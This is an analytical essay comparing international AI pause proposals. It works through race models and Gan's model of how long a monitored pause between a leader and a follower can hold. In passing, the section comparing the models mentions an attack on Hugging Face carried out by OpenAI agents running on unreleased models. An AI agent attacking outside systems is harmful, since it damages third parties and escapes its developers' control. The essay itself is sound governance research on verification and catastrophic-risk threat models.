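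The AI Futures Project believes secrecy leaves officials dependent on the companies they regulate, because few other experts have seen the latest evidence. Those companies' staff have an interest in a favourable decision. *Total research transparency would be nice*, which supports Plan A, treats openness as the main way to decide what the rules should be. Openness would also let courts and the public check whether a regulator was punishing a company for its politics or for a real danger.

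MIRI's proposed halt would leave officials with fewer such decisions. They would not have to judge whether a new frontier model was safe, because training one would be banned. But they would still have to decide which techniques belong on the approved list and which research is too dangerous to publish. The technical body could also allow training runs above the limit for purposes such as medicine and safety testing. Outsiders would have little evidence to challenge these decisions with, so a halt would reduce the problem of bad regulation but not remove it.

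The main objection to Plan A's openness is that covert projects would get every published breakthrough immediately. Regulators could forbid the declared sites from using a breakthrough, but covert projects would ignore the ban. The plan's safety therefore depends on how well regulators can hold back algorithmic progress.

The main objection to MIRI's halt is that it would give up benefits of better AI and the American lead, and that governments could misuse its powers to watch researchers and control computing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that continuing the race could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. The risk of abuse under a treaty seems smaller, but it could last for decades, because the halt ends only when AI no longer poses a catastrophic danger.

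A long halt could also slow safety research. Alignment researchers would have to work with existing models and small new ones, which may not show the faults that matter in more capable systems. Plan A would avoid this by pausing later and using AI for alignment work. Scher and colleagues call this reliance on AI an irresponsible gamble, since AI systems might not be able to solve the problem until they are already dangerous.

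MIRI also has a practical reason for wanting an early halt. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to monitor how people use it as well as what developers train. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. Amodei wrote a year later that AI was helping to build its successors. If he is right, a halt would now need closer monitoring of existing models than the draft describes, since they could help with forbidden research.

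Both proposals therefore depend on regulators recognising new methods. MIRI's proposal makes this easier, at least at declared sites, because any method outside the approved list breaks the rules, so regulators don't have to decide how much progress is too much. Plan A gives regulators more help from outside experts. Some of that help would also be compatible with a halt. If medium-sized runs used only techniques that were already widely known, the coalition could publish the code for outsiders to check while keeping the training data private. This would reveal few new methods, and the public could see whether officials were applying the list fairly.

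## Race models: when seeing the rival's progress raises or lowers the danger

An agreement that hides methods can still show each side how far the other has come. A government that learns this may relax because its lead is large, or cut corners because its rival is close behind. Three mathematical models help show when each reaction is likely. In all three, competitors see only how far their rivals have come, so watching a rival does not help anyone catch up.

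The solutions to these models are equilibria, situations in which no competitor would do better by changing only its own plan. The numbers in the models are assumptions that make the reasoning concrete, and nobody has measured them for the United States and China.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works is equal to the winner's safety level. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster for everyone.

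A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster. Here e is enmity, which ranges from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ is how much capability matters in deciding the race, and the smaller it is, the more a team can gain by cutting corners.

Suppose two teams with enmity 1 and µ = 2 know each other's capabilities, which are 1.5 for the leader and 1.2 for the follower. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, it would score 1.0, and the follower could win with any safety level below 0.2. The follower would do so because it prefers a small chance of success to losing. The leader therefore cuts its safety level to 0.3, the size of the gap in capability. The follower could then draw level only by giving up all precautions, which would make a disaster certain. The leader wins,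 with a 70% risk of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, the follower would have less reason to overtake, and the leader could keep its safety level at 0.6.

If each team knows only its own capability, its best safety level in this example is half that capability. The leader chooses 0.75 and still wins, but the risk is only 25%, much lower than when each team also knows its rival's capability.

When the follower is weak, knowing its capability lowers the risk instead. If its capability is 0.4 and the leader knows this, the leader can take every precaution and still win, so there is no risk. Without that knowledge, the leader chooses 0.75 as before and the risk stays at 25%.

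Armstrong's model also includes teams that don't know even their own capability. With enmity 1 and µ = 2, if such a team reduced its safety level by 0.1, it would raise its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points, but would also add 10 points of risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so both teams choose complete safety.

The table gives the average risk of disaster over all possible capabilities, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

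| Race | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When teams know only their own capability, the winner cuts corners only if it is weak, which requires every other team to be weak too. When capabilities are public, two strong teams will also cut corners if they are close. As µ grows, close races become rare more slowly than races in which every team is weak, so public knowledge is more dangerous in the first two rows. In the third row, every team is weak and would cut corners without knowing its rivals' capabilities, so public knowledge reduces the danger by letting a clear leader take more care.

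Armstrong and colleagues conclude that it is safest if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They thought AI research in 2013 was close to this situation, when people knew their resources but not which route would lead to powerful AI. The situation is much less realistic now that developers regularly test their models against their rivals'. For 2026, the useful comparison is between each team knowing only its own capability and each team knowing everyone's. Which is safer depends on the enmity between teams and on how much capability matters.

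### How luck changes the result

The best-prepared team always wins in Armstrong's model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the set-up but let luck help to decide a race between two states. Each state's performance is again its capability minus its safety level. If state 1 has performance k₁ and state 2 has k₂, state 1 wins with probability

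e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20.

Higher decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because a small reduction in precautions then greatly increases the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge. In a simulated example with enmity 0.9 and µ = 1.44, public knowledge is safer up to a decisiveness of about 6 and riskier above that.

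In a close race where each state knows the other's capability, both cut corners because a tiny advantage may decide the outcome. When luck matters more, such an advantage is worth little and both quickly restore their precautions. A weak state that knows only its own capability restores them more slowly, because it still assumes that it is probably behind and takes risks to catch up.

Emery-Xu and colleagues confirm Armstrong's warning about public knowledge for decisive races between bitter rivals, but find the opposite for races that depend more on luck. The harm from public knowledge can also be small. If luck played no part, Armstrong's formulas would give a risk of about 49% in the simulated example whether knowledge was private or public.

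The historical cases offered in support are at most suggestive. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own long-range missiles. By 1961, when the Americans learned that they were ahead, they had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible disclosure might have prevented this race. But even after learning that it was ahead, the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

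They contrast this with the launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in October 1957, which showed the Americans that the Soviet Union was closer than they had thought. President Eisenhower gave the delayed American programme new priority, and the United States launched a satellite four months later. This fits the prediction that public knowledge speeds up a close race.

The atomic bomb is an example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb was possible. The United States then spent heavily and worked in secret. But it had also entered the war, which would have made its government hurry even if the physics had stayed uncertain.

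AI development today has features of both kinds of race. Developers improve existing types of model by adding compute, which makes progress fairly predictable and suggests high decisiveness. But new methods still appear unexpectedly, and a developer with far fewer chips sometimes comes close to the leaders. Nobody can say which side of the switching point the race is on.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster. This describes AI better than a race in which only the winner runs a test, since an experimental model can do damage before anyone has won. Each state then takes fewer precautions, because its rival gets some of the benefit. If winner and loser affect safety equally and enmity is 0.9, states that know neither their own capability nor their rival's choose a safety level up to 45% lower than if only the winner affected safety.

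### Two firms that can stop

The competitors in these two models choose their precautions once and cannot respond to each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study competitors who can watch each other and stop. They write about two firms but note that the model may also apply to the United States and China.

Both firms start with the same technology and advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never resume. A firm's income rises with its own technology and falls as its rival's improves. While either firm is advancing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' income. The chance of this depends only on the more advanced firm's technology, and both firms know it. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and each keeps earning from the technology it has.

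Suppose first that each firm sees at once when the other stops, and that both know they are rational. In a simple version of the model, a firm's own progress increases its income at a rate of 50% a year, and its rival's progress reduces it at 25%. The risk of disaster rises as the technology advances. Both firms stop when the disaster rate reaches 50% a year, because the risk of going further alone would then outweigh the added income. Each is willing to stop because it knows the other will see it stop and do the same.

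A disaster rate of 50% a year is still extremely high. If the firms could make a binding agreement, they would account for the harm each one's progress does to the other and stop at 25%. Perfect transparency therefore prevents an endless race in this model, but an enforceable limit would keep the risk lower.

With slower detection, a firm that stops falls behind until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If detection is slow enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, so racing until the disaster is one equilibrium, though there are others in which both firms stop. If detection is fast enough, the firms always stop eventually, but they may go past the point where they would have stopped with perfect transparency, because each hopes the other will stop first. As the delay in detection shortens, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion.

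### Why faster detection can undo a joint stop

Fudenberg and Koh then make each firm unsure whether its rival is rational or a "crazy" type that never stops. Trust here means the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

Their numerical example assumes that the technology has already become very dangerous. If its rates are yearly, racing leads to a disaster after one year on average. Each year, a firm's own progress adds 50% to its income, its rival's progress takes away 25%, and firms discount future income by 10%. Each firm's future income is then worth 10 times its current yearly income if both stop now, but only 1.18 times if both race until the disaster.

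Two rational firms can either stop together on a date both expect, or one can stop first and rely on the other to follow when it notices. Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive because a rational rival follows sooner, so the first firm spends less time falling behind and less time exposed to the rival's experiments.

Faster detection of whether a rival has stopped makes it harder for firms to stop together. A firm that expects its rival to stop on the agreed date can keep going until it has proof. If the rival turns out to be crazy and keeps going, the firm has not fallen behind. If the rival has stopped, the firm gains a small lead and then stops too. Waiting is risky because the firm's own research could cause the disaster before the proof arrives. Faster detection shortens the wait, which makes cheating on the date less risky.

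The next table shows the effect when each firm thinks there is an 8.3% chance that the other is rational. It gives the value of each choice in years of current income, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas.

| Average delay before a stop is noticed | Stop on the date, if a rational rival does too | Wait for proof, if a rational rival stops on the date | Stop first, if a rational rival follows on noticing | Race on, if nobody stops |
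|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 1 month | 1.51 | 1.87 | 1.43 | 1.18 |

With a delay of four years, each firm does better to stop on the agreed date than to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so a joint stop can hold. With a delay of one year, each firm does better to wait, but stopping first is still worse than racing on, so neither firm stops. With a delay of one month, stopping first is better than racing on, so one firm can stop first and lead the other to stop.

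In this example, greater transparency prevents a joint early stop once the average delay drops below about 2.3 years. An early stop becomes possible again only when the delay falls below about seven months, where stopping first becomes worthwhile. Between these points, better monitoring makes the outcome worse.

When stopping becomes possible again, it also works differently, because one firm has to stop first. At this level of trust and with a one-month detection delay, the firms still cannot rely on a common date, since waiting is worth 1.87 and stopping only 1.51. Two rational firms will certainly stop if both expect the same one to go first. If it is unclear who should go first, each may hold out for the other. Fudenberg and Koh prove an upper limit on the chance that two rational firms then race for ever, which is 38% in this example and would still be 30% with instant detection.

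### How much trust a stop needs

Fudenberg and Koh divide trust into three ranges. With low trust, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. With intermediate trust, rational firms can either stop together immediately or race for ever in equilibrium. With high trust, they can still stop together immediately, and the upper limit on the chance that two rational firms race for ever falls quickly as trust rises.

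In the example, with a delay of four years, trust is low below 7% and high above 30%. If each firm gives the other a 50% chance of being rational, the chance that two rational firms race for ever is at most 19%. This limit is the square of the ratio between the odds at the 30% boundary (0.43 to 1) and the actual odds (1 to 1).

The boundaries move as detection improves.

| Average delay | Least trust needed to stop together | Least trust needed to stop first |
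|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7% | 30% |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% |
| 1 month | 52% | 5% |

By the last two rows, the boundaries have crossed and the intermediate range has disappeared. In those rows, firms with enough trust to stop first but too little to stop together can avoid an endless race only if one leads and the other follows. Below about 4.7%, no speed of detection is enough.

These levels of trust look low because the example makes racing so deadly. A firm that expects racing to ruin it within about a year will stop even if there is only a small chance that its rival will follow. If the disaster rate were 55% a year instead of 100%, with everything else unchanged and a delay of four years, a joint stop would need trust of 53% instead of 7%. If the rate were below 50%, a firm would keep going even if it knew that its rival had stopped. Two governments that doubt the danger therefore need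 more than better monitoring, because if they think the risk is low enough, stopping is not in their interest.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, draws a simpler lesson from the model in *Import AI 468*. He argues that slowing AI will require companies to share information about their development, and tools to verify it, and he compares this to nuclear arms control. He also quotes the finding that transparency can prevent an early stop, but his recommendation does not address it. If monitoring improves gradually while trust stays limited, monitoring could remain for years in the range where it does harm.

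### Which assumptions fit two governments with several companies each

| | Armstrong and colleagues | Emery-Xu and colleagues | Fudenberg and Koh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors | Any number | Two | Two |
| What they may learn | How capable the others are | How capable the other is | That the other has stopped |
| Can they respond to each other? | No | No | Yes, by stopping |
| Can one start ahead? | Yes | Yes | No |
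| Whose work can cause the disaster? | The winner's | The winner's, or both in an extension | That of whoever is ahead |

Governments watch each other for years and can change course, so *Racing to Ruin* is closer to the problem an agreement would have to solve. It also places the danger in development itself. The attack on Hugging Face supports that choice, because the OpenAI agents that carried it out ran on unreleased models. But a disaster in the paper's model always ends everything for both sides, whereas most AI incidents would leave both countries able to continue. A government that expects a serious but limited accident has less reason to stop.

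The assumption that the competitors are level fits less well. Chinese models have lagged US ones by about seven months on average, and a permanent stop would preserve that gap. Gan's model of a pause allows for a leader and a follower. Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's models do too, but neither lets the two sides agree to stop.

If each country's companies act independently, the race has more than two competitors. In Armstrong's model, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to 67% when capabilities are public, enmity is 1 and µ is 2. But if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, adding teams lowers the risk because a weak team is less likely to win.

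In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a critical market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Consolidation among firms can improve the outcome in some circumstances. A government that can make its companies stop would have a similar effect, because it turns several competitors into one.

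A sincere government that cannot control its companies looks much like Fudenberg and Koh's crazy type, because its country's research continues after it has promised to stop. If a country has five leading companies and each independently has a 90% chance of obeying an order to halt, the chance that all five obey is 59%. Domestic licensing and inspections could raise that chance, and they would increase the rival's trust more than another statement of good intentions by the president.

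The two governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas both firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know the exact risk. This difference probably matters more than whether the competitors are firms or states. If only one government thinks the risk exceeds the benefit of continuing, the other will not stop when it does. Sharing safety information could help by bringing their estimates closer together, although evidence that AI is safer than they feared would make both less willing to stop.

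The model would be more realistic, but also more complicated, if it let countries restart AI research after a halt. Fudenberg and Koh expect that the threat of restarting could support an earlier stop, but could also prolong a race that would otherwise have ended.

Danger may also remain after research stops, because people can still misuse existing models or lose control of them. A competitor then weighs the benefit of further progress against the added risk, not the total risk. If the lasting risk is 10% a year, another year of progress would add 2 percentage points, and future income is discounted by 10% a year, the competitor stops once that progress would add less than 10% to its income. If the lasting risk is already 30%, it continues until progress would add less than 5%, because it has less expected future income to lose.

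### What this means for partial disclosure

Disclosing how capable a programme is and disclosing whether it has stopped are different policies, and the models give reasons to treat them differently.

Sharing exact capability information without limits is a gamble, because it calms a race if the gap turns out to be large and intensifies it if the gap turns out to be small. Each side would learn mainly about the other's unreleased AI systems. If the leader's unreleased system was far ahead, disclosure might persuade the follower to stop taking risks, or to hurry. The race models cover only the first reaction, because followers in them cannot add resources.

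An exact score would also show a close rival how small an advantage could win the race, which is another reason to report only whether a model has passed an agreed danger level.

Monitoring whether the other side has stopped is more useful, but how fast it must be depends on the kind of stop. A halt on a common date works only if each side loses more than it gains by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. In the example with a delay of one month and trust of 8.3%, the penalty for continuing after the rival had stopped would have to be at least 4.4 years of income. The governments could avoid much of this problem by placing inspectors in the data centres before the date, so that both sides could see the chips being switched off together. If they cannot agree on penalties or inspections, they should decide in advance which side stops first.

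A government could also go first with only part of its programme, for example by closing one large training site and inviting inspectors to confirm it. None of the three models includes such small steps. But if the step were a real sacrifice and the rival could verify it, it would be evidence that the government is able and willing to stop, and the rival could respond without risking its whole position. As Coe and Vaynman's theory of arms control implies, inspectors should see as little as possible beyond the fact that the site has closed.

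Sharing methods is a separate decision, because it changes the gap in capability. In the two-team example, a leader with a capability of 1.5 takes no risk when it knows that its rival is at 0.4. If shared research raised the rival to 1.2, and capabilities were still public, the risk would rise to 70%. Under an enforced capability ceiling, neither side could win by cutting corners, so governments that intend to open their research should have the ceiling working first. *The IAEA Solution* models a milder bargain, in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. For AI, the leader might share medical or scientific applications, which would reward the follower for its restraint without helping it to train a more capable general-purpose model.

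## A pause between a leader and a follower: how long it can hold

Once both sides have stopped, either may secretly resume. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long two unequal countries can keep a pause going under that threat. Unlike the race models, the paper includes diffusion from the leader to the follower. One can therefore use its equations to estimate how much open research would weaken a pause, although Gan does not.

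### How quickly a follower catches a halted leader

Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can do all machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader would get from 0 to 1 in 18 months. In the main example, the leader pauses at 0 when the follower is six months behind, at −0.0585.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month. With Gan's figures, its monthly progress is

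a × 2^(t/12) × 10^B + δ × (L − B)

L and B are the capabilities of the leader and the follower, and t is the number of months since the pause began. The first term is the follower's own research. It starts from a, about 0.0016, doubles every 12 months as compute grows, and speeds up as the follower's AI improves, because better AI helps with research. In the second term, δ, about 0.106, is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

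At the start, the follower's own research adds 0.0014 a month (0.0016 × 10^−0.0585, or 0.0016 × 0.874). Diffusion adds 0.0062 (0.106 × 0.0585), or 81% of the total. Doubling the speed of diffusion would raise the follower's progress from 0.0076 to 0.0139 a month, a factor of about 1.8.

The follower needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. It would need less than eight at its initial speed, but it slows down because diffusion fades as the gap closes, so its later progress comes mostly from its own research.

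Gan calculated the 81% from two estimates in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead at four to eight months and guesses that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The longer the catch-up takes compared with the lead, the more the follower must have been relying on diffusion. In a simplified version of the model, a four-month lead implies a diffusion share of 94%, and an eight-month lead implies 58%. The seven-month average lag that Epoch AI measured would give about 70%, but nobody has measured how long China would need to catch a leader that had stopped.

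### What a leader can do without an agreement

Lifland recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. The negotiators would have at most a year before China overtook the United States, according to Gan's figures.

A leader that slows down can stay ahead much longer than one that stops. Diffusion ends when the gap closes, so the leader only has to match the follower's own research. In Gan's example this takes less than 1% of the leader's compute, although the lead eventually becomes too small to give the leader any time to react.

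The timing of the leader's slowdown also matters. The AI Futures Project would prefer most of the slowdown to come later, when AI is both more dangerous and more useful for safety research. In Gan's simulation, a limit on monthly risk has this effect. It reduces the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but with the follower still racing, the chance of a catastrophe from either country rises from 80% to 97%. The follower, which has done less safety research, catches up when AI is at its most capable.

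A steadier limit works better in the simulation. If the leader spends 5% of its compute on capability research and 25% on safety throughout, the chance of catastrophe falls to 41%. The AI Futures Project suggests the same shares for American companies, with the other 70% serving customers. These probabilities depend on assumed risks, but they show why a rule that makes one country's programme safer may not reduce the risk to the world.

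### What each side gains from a joint pause

In the same simulation, a 12-month joint pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, and a 36-month pause lowers it to 2.3%. Both countries continue safety research during the pause, and neither loses ground to the other. These figures assume that the first country to reach the top of the scale can end the danger from the other's AI. If it cannot, a 24-month pause leaves the risk at 79% instead of 7%.

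Gan uses a simple game, with its own, milder risks, to test whether governments would keep such an agreement. He assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Each country values survival at 1 and full control of the most powerful AI at another 4. The two split that 4 equally unless one gets away with cheating. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

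| What happens | Calculation | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and the other does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing. Of this, 0.9 comes from the lower risk and 0.6 from the money saved. But each would do better still by advancing in secret, so the agreement needs monitoring.

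If monitoring exposes cheating in time, the other country restarts and both are back in the race, with a payoff of 1.0. Otherwise the cheating country gets 3.2. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5, the payoff from complying. If inspectors have 12 months to find a secret project, reaching that chance requires monitoring that would find one in 31 months on average. In the example, monitoring of this quality lowers each country's payoff by 0.86, which is less than its gain of 1.5.

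A government might want more protection than a 32% chance of timely detection, because an attempt to cheat would still succeed 68% of the time and the agreement would depend on the other side deciding that the gamble was a bad one. By Gan's formulas, a 50% chance of timely detection would cost 1.56 at the start of the pause, slightly more than the agreement is worth to either country. Governments that did not trust each other to weigh the gamble this way would need much cheaper monitoring.

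### Why the response window gets shorter

The main difficulty is that both countries keep adding compute during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. After a two-year pause, the follower's own research would start at 0.0056 a month instead of 0.0014. The follower would catch the halted leader in 5.74 months, even though the gap between them had not changed during the pause.

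The response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. Gan sets the restart time at zero in the main example. A shorter window makes inspections more expensive because inspectors have to detect cheating faster.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring to deter it | Is the gain of 1.5 enough to pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
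| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but each country would rather race than pay for them.

Gan varies the assumptions to see how far this date moves.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
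|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Verified, equal safety research in both countries | 25.5 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 31.8 |
| Monitoring at twice the cost | Cannot start |
| Two months needed to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

The example has a planned pause of 36 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds for as long as the game applies, which is until month 31.8. After that, the pause would end on schedule before a cheat could catch up.

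Equal safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, so both countries have more to lose by ending it. Gan takes the 32% reduction in risk from the simulation and applies it to the game, which lowers the risk during a joint pause from 10% to 6.8%. Complying is then worth about 2.6 instead of 2.5, and the agreement can survive with a window of only 5.44 months.

Each side would have to check that the other's safety research was genuine. For domestic rules, the AI Futures Project suggests making companies publish their safety code and results, so that they gain nothing by using compute reserved for safety on capability research. It acknowledges that a company might then keep its newest methods out of its safety experiments, making them less useful. To address this, it suggests starting with about 5% of compute, letting companies withhold approved details such as a model's architecture,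 and giving auditors the full records. Two countries could verify safety research in the same way without publishing everything that makes their models capable.

### Five years under Plan A

Gan presents the shrinking window as a test for Plan A, whose pause would last from 2035 to 2040. In Gan's main example, the pause fails after less than a third of that time. If the example is extended to five years, Gan's equation suggests that halving the cost of monitoring would be enough only until about month 37. By month 60 the follower could catch up in little more than a month, so monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes, and the leader would have to restart within weeks.

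The comparison with Plan A could be even less favourable, since both countries would have shared their methods for years and reached the same ceiling, leaving no lead to preserve. Gan also considers equal rivals, where any secret progress puts the cheat ahead immediately. If a lead of six months of full-speed progress is decisive, the pause cannot start. If a decisive lead takes 12 months, the pause can hold until month 12.4, and if it takes the full 18 months, until month 22.8. For the pause to last five years, a decisive lead would have to be about 49 months of full-speed progress.

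Plan A addresses this by having its governments control the supply of new chips. The date depends heavily on how fast compute grows. If compute doubled every 12 months instead of every six and the other numbers in the main example stayed the same, the pause could hold until about month 42. If compute stopped growing, the follower would always need about 15 months to catch up, and the agreement would not run out of time. Gan does not make these two calculations, but they follow from the equation.

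The cheating party in the model can also use all the compute it adds during the pause. Under Plan A, a covert project would have only its hidden chips, whose number should grow slowly if at all. *Plan A*, a follow-up post with ideas for further work, mentions a variant that would limit capabilities mainly by limiting compute, which would be easier to enforce than limits on algorithms.

Gan's result is therefore a strong argument against a pause that does not restrict chip production, but a weaker one against Plan A as a whole. If chip controls failed or governments became unwilling to destroy valuable data centres, the five-year pause would face the problem he describes.

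### How much depends on the assumptions

The lead, the catch-up time, the 18-month takeoff and the 75% risk of catastrophe are all inputs from the AI Futures Project, which offered the last two "for the sake of example". Slowing the takeoff to 36 months only moves the last date from month 18.9 to 19.1.

The speed of the follower's own research affects the length of the pause much more. In the main example, this research runs at 13% of the leader's speed, which Gan calculates a programme could reach with 1.7% of the leader's compute. By the same rule, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, which is closer to the gap between Anthropic and its smaller Chinese competitors, would reach about 32%. Gan's alternative cases keep the six-month lag but give the follower more research of its own and less diffusion. The pause then holds until month 8.0 if the follower's research runs at 27%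 of the leader's speed, and until month 2.5 if it runs at 42%.

Gan's values for survival and control are not based on evidence. The result changes considerably when the simulation's risks replace the game's assumed ones. A race then carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, so the leader would rather be overtaken than restart, and its threat to respond is not believable. Safety research makes the threat believable after about six months, and the pause can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the countries have little reason to pause, and the agreement ends almost as soon as it begins. The agreement works best at intermediate risks, when the countries want to avoid a race but the leader can still believably threaten one.

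The game also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. Yet in the simulation, the leader still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6, even if the follower cheats from the start and the leader waits the full 36 months. Cheating would then give the follower only a temporary advantage, though this might be enough to win a war or a cyber conflict. If the aim is to reach the top first, the response window in the main example is less important than Gan assumes.

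Even when a pause can hold, it may not, because racing remains an equilibrium if each country expects the other to race, however good the monitoring is. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. Real inspectors would sometimes have to decide whether unexplained power use came from a covert project or a faulty meter.

### What open research would do to the window

Gan keeps the diffusion rate fixed in his game, so transparency never speeds up diffusion. He acknowledges that publishing research would affect the rate, but calculates only the benefit of secrecy. If governments halved the rate, the follower would need 14.9 months to catch a halted leader instead of 12. The calculations that follow use his equation but are not his.

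Suppose that open research doubled the diffusion rate and changed nothing else.

| | Gan's diffusion rate | Twice that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's progress in the first month if it cheats | 0.0076 | 0.0139 |
| Months to catch up, at the start of the pause | 12.0 | 8.9 |
| Months to catch up, after two years | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| Last month in which the pause can hold | 18.9 | About 11 |

At a little over three times Gan's rate, the pause could not start, because the follower would need less than 6.89 months from the beginning. Diffusion matters less as the pause goes on, because growing compute lets the follower do more of the work itself.

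Openness might also make monitoring cheaper. In the example with doubled diffusion, cutting the cost of monitoring by about 20% would bring the last date back to month 18.9. With a larger cut, openness would lengthen the pause even though it helps a cheat catch up. Public records could plausibly save that much at declared sites, where rival researchers would do some of the inspectors' work for free. They would be less useful for exposing a hidden site, which publishes nothing.

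Faster diffusion would shorten the time the leader could pause alone from 12 months to about nine. In this model, the leader would learn nothing from the follower in return. Its main gains would be cheaper monitoring and a follower with more reason to keep the agreement.

The follower would have more reason to comply if open research improved its prospects in a race. Gan finds that if the leader would get 55% of the control in a race instead of half, the follower is more tempted to cheat and the pause holds only until month 10.8. If sharing methods made that split even but also doubled the diffusion rate, the two effects would roughly cancel out, and the pause would hold until about month 11. The follower could also cheat faster, so its compliance would need closer checking even though it had less reason to cheat.

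Monitoring can spread methods, and Gan's cost figures don't include this danger. If the follower also learned something from each inspection about how the leader trains its models, more monitoring would increase diffusion, shorten the window and create a need for still more monitoring. Whether this ended in a workable agreement would depend on how much each inspection revealed about the leader's methods.

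During a complete pause in capability research, neither country has new methods to publish. The leader could release its existing methods, but this would help a cheating follower catch up and do little to show whether anyone was cheating. The two governments could keep those methods closed and still open their chip records and safety research. Under Plan A, they could not keep the methods closed, because the research would have been public for years before the pause began.

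The AI Futures Project thinks transparency that reveals algorithms is more attractive to the United States in a joint slowdown than in a domestic one, but says this depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the algorithms anyway. If they already get most of them within months, publication could not come close to doubling the rate at which algorithms spread, and even a small saving on monitoring would make up for the loss.
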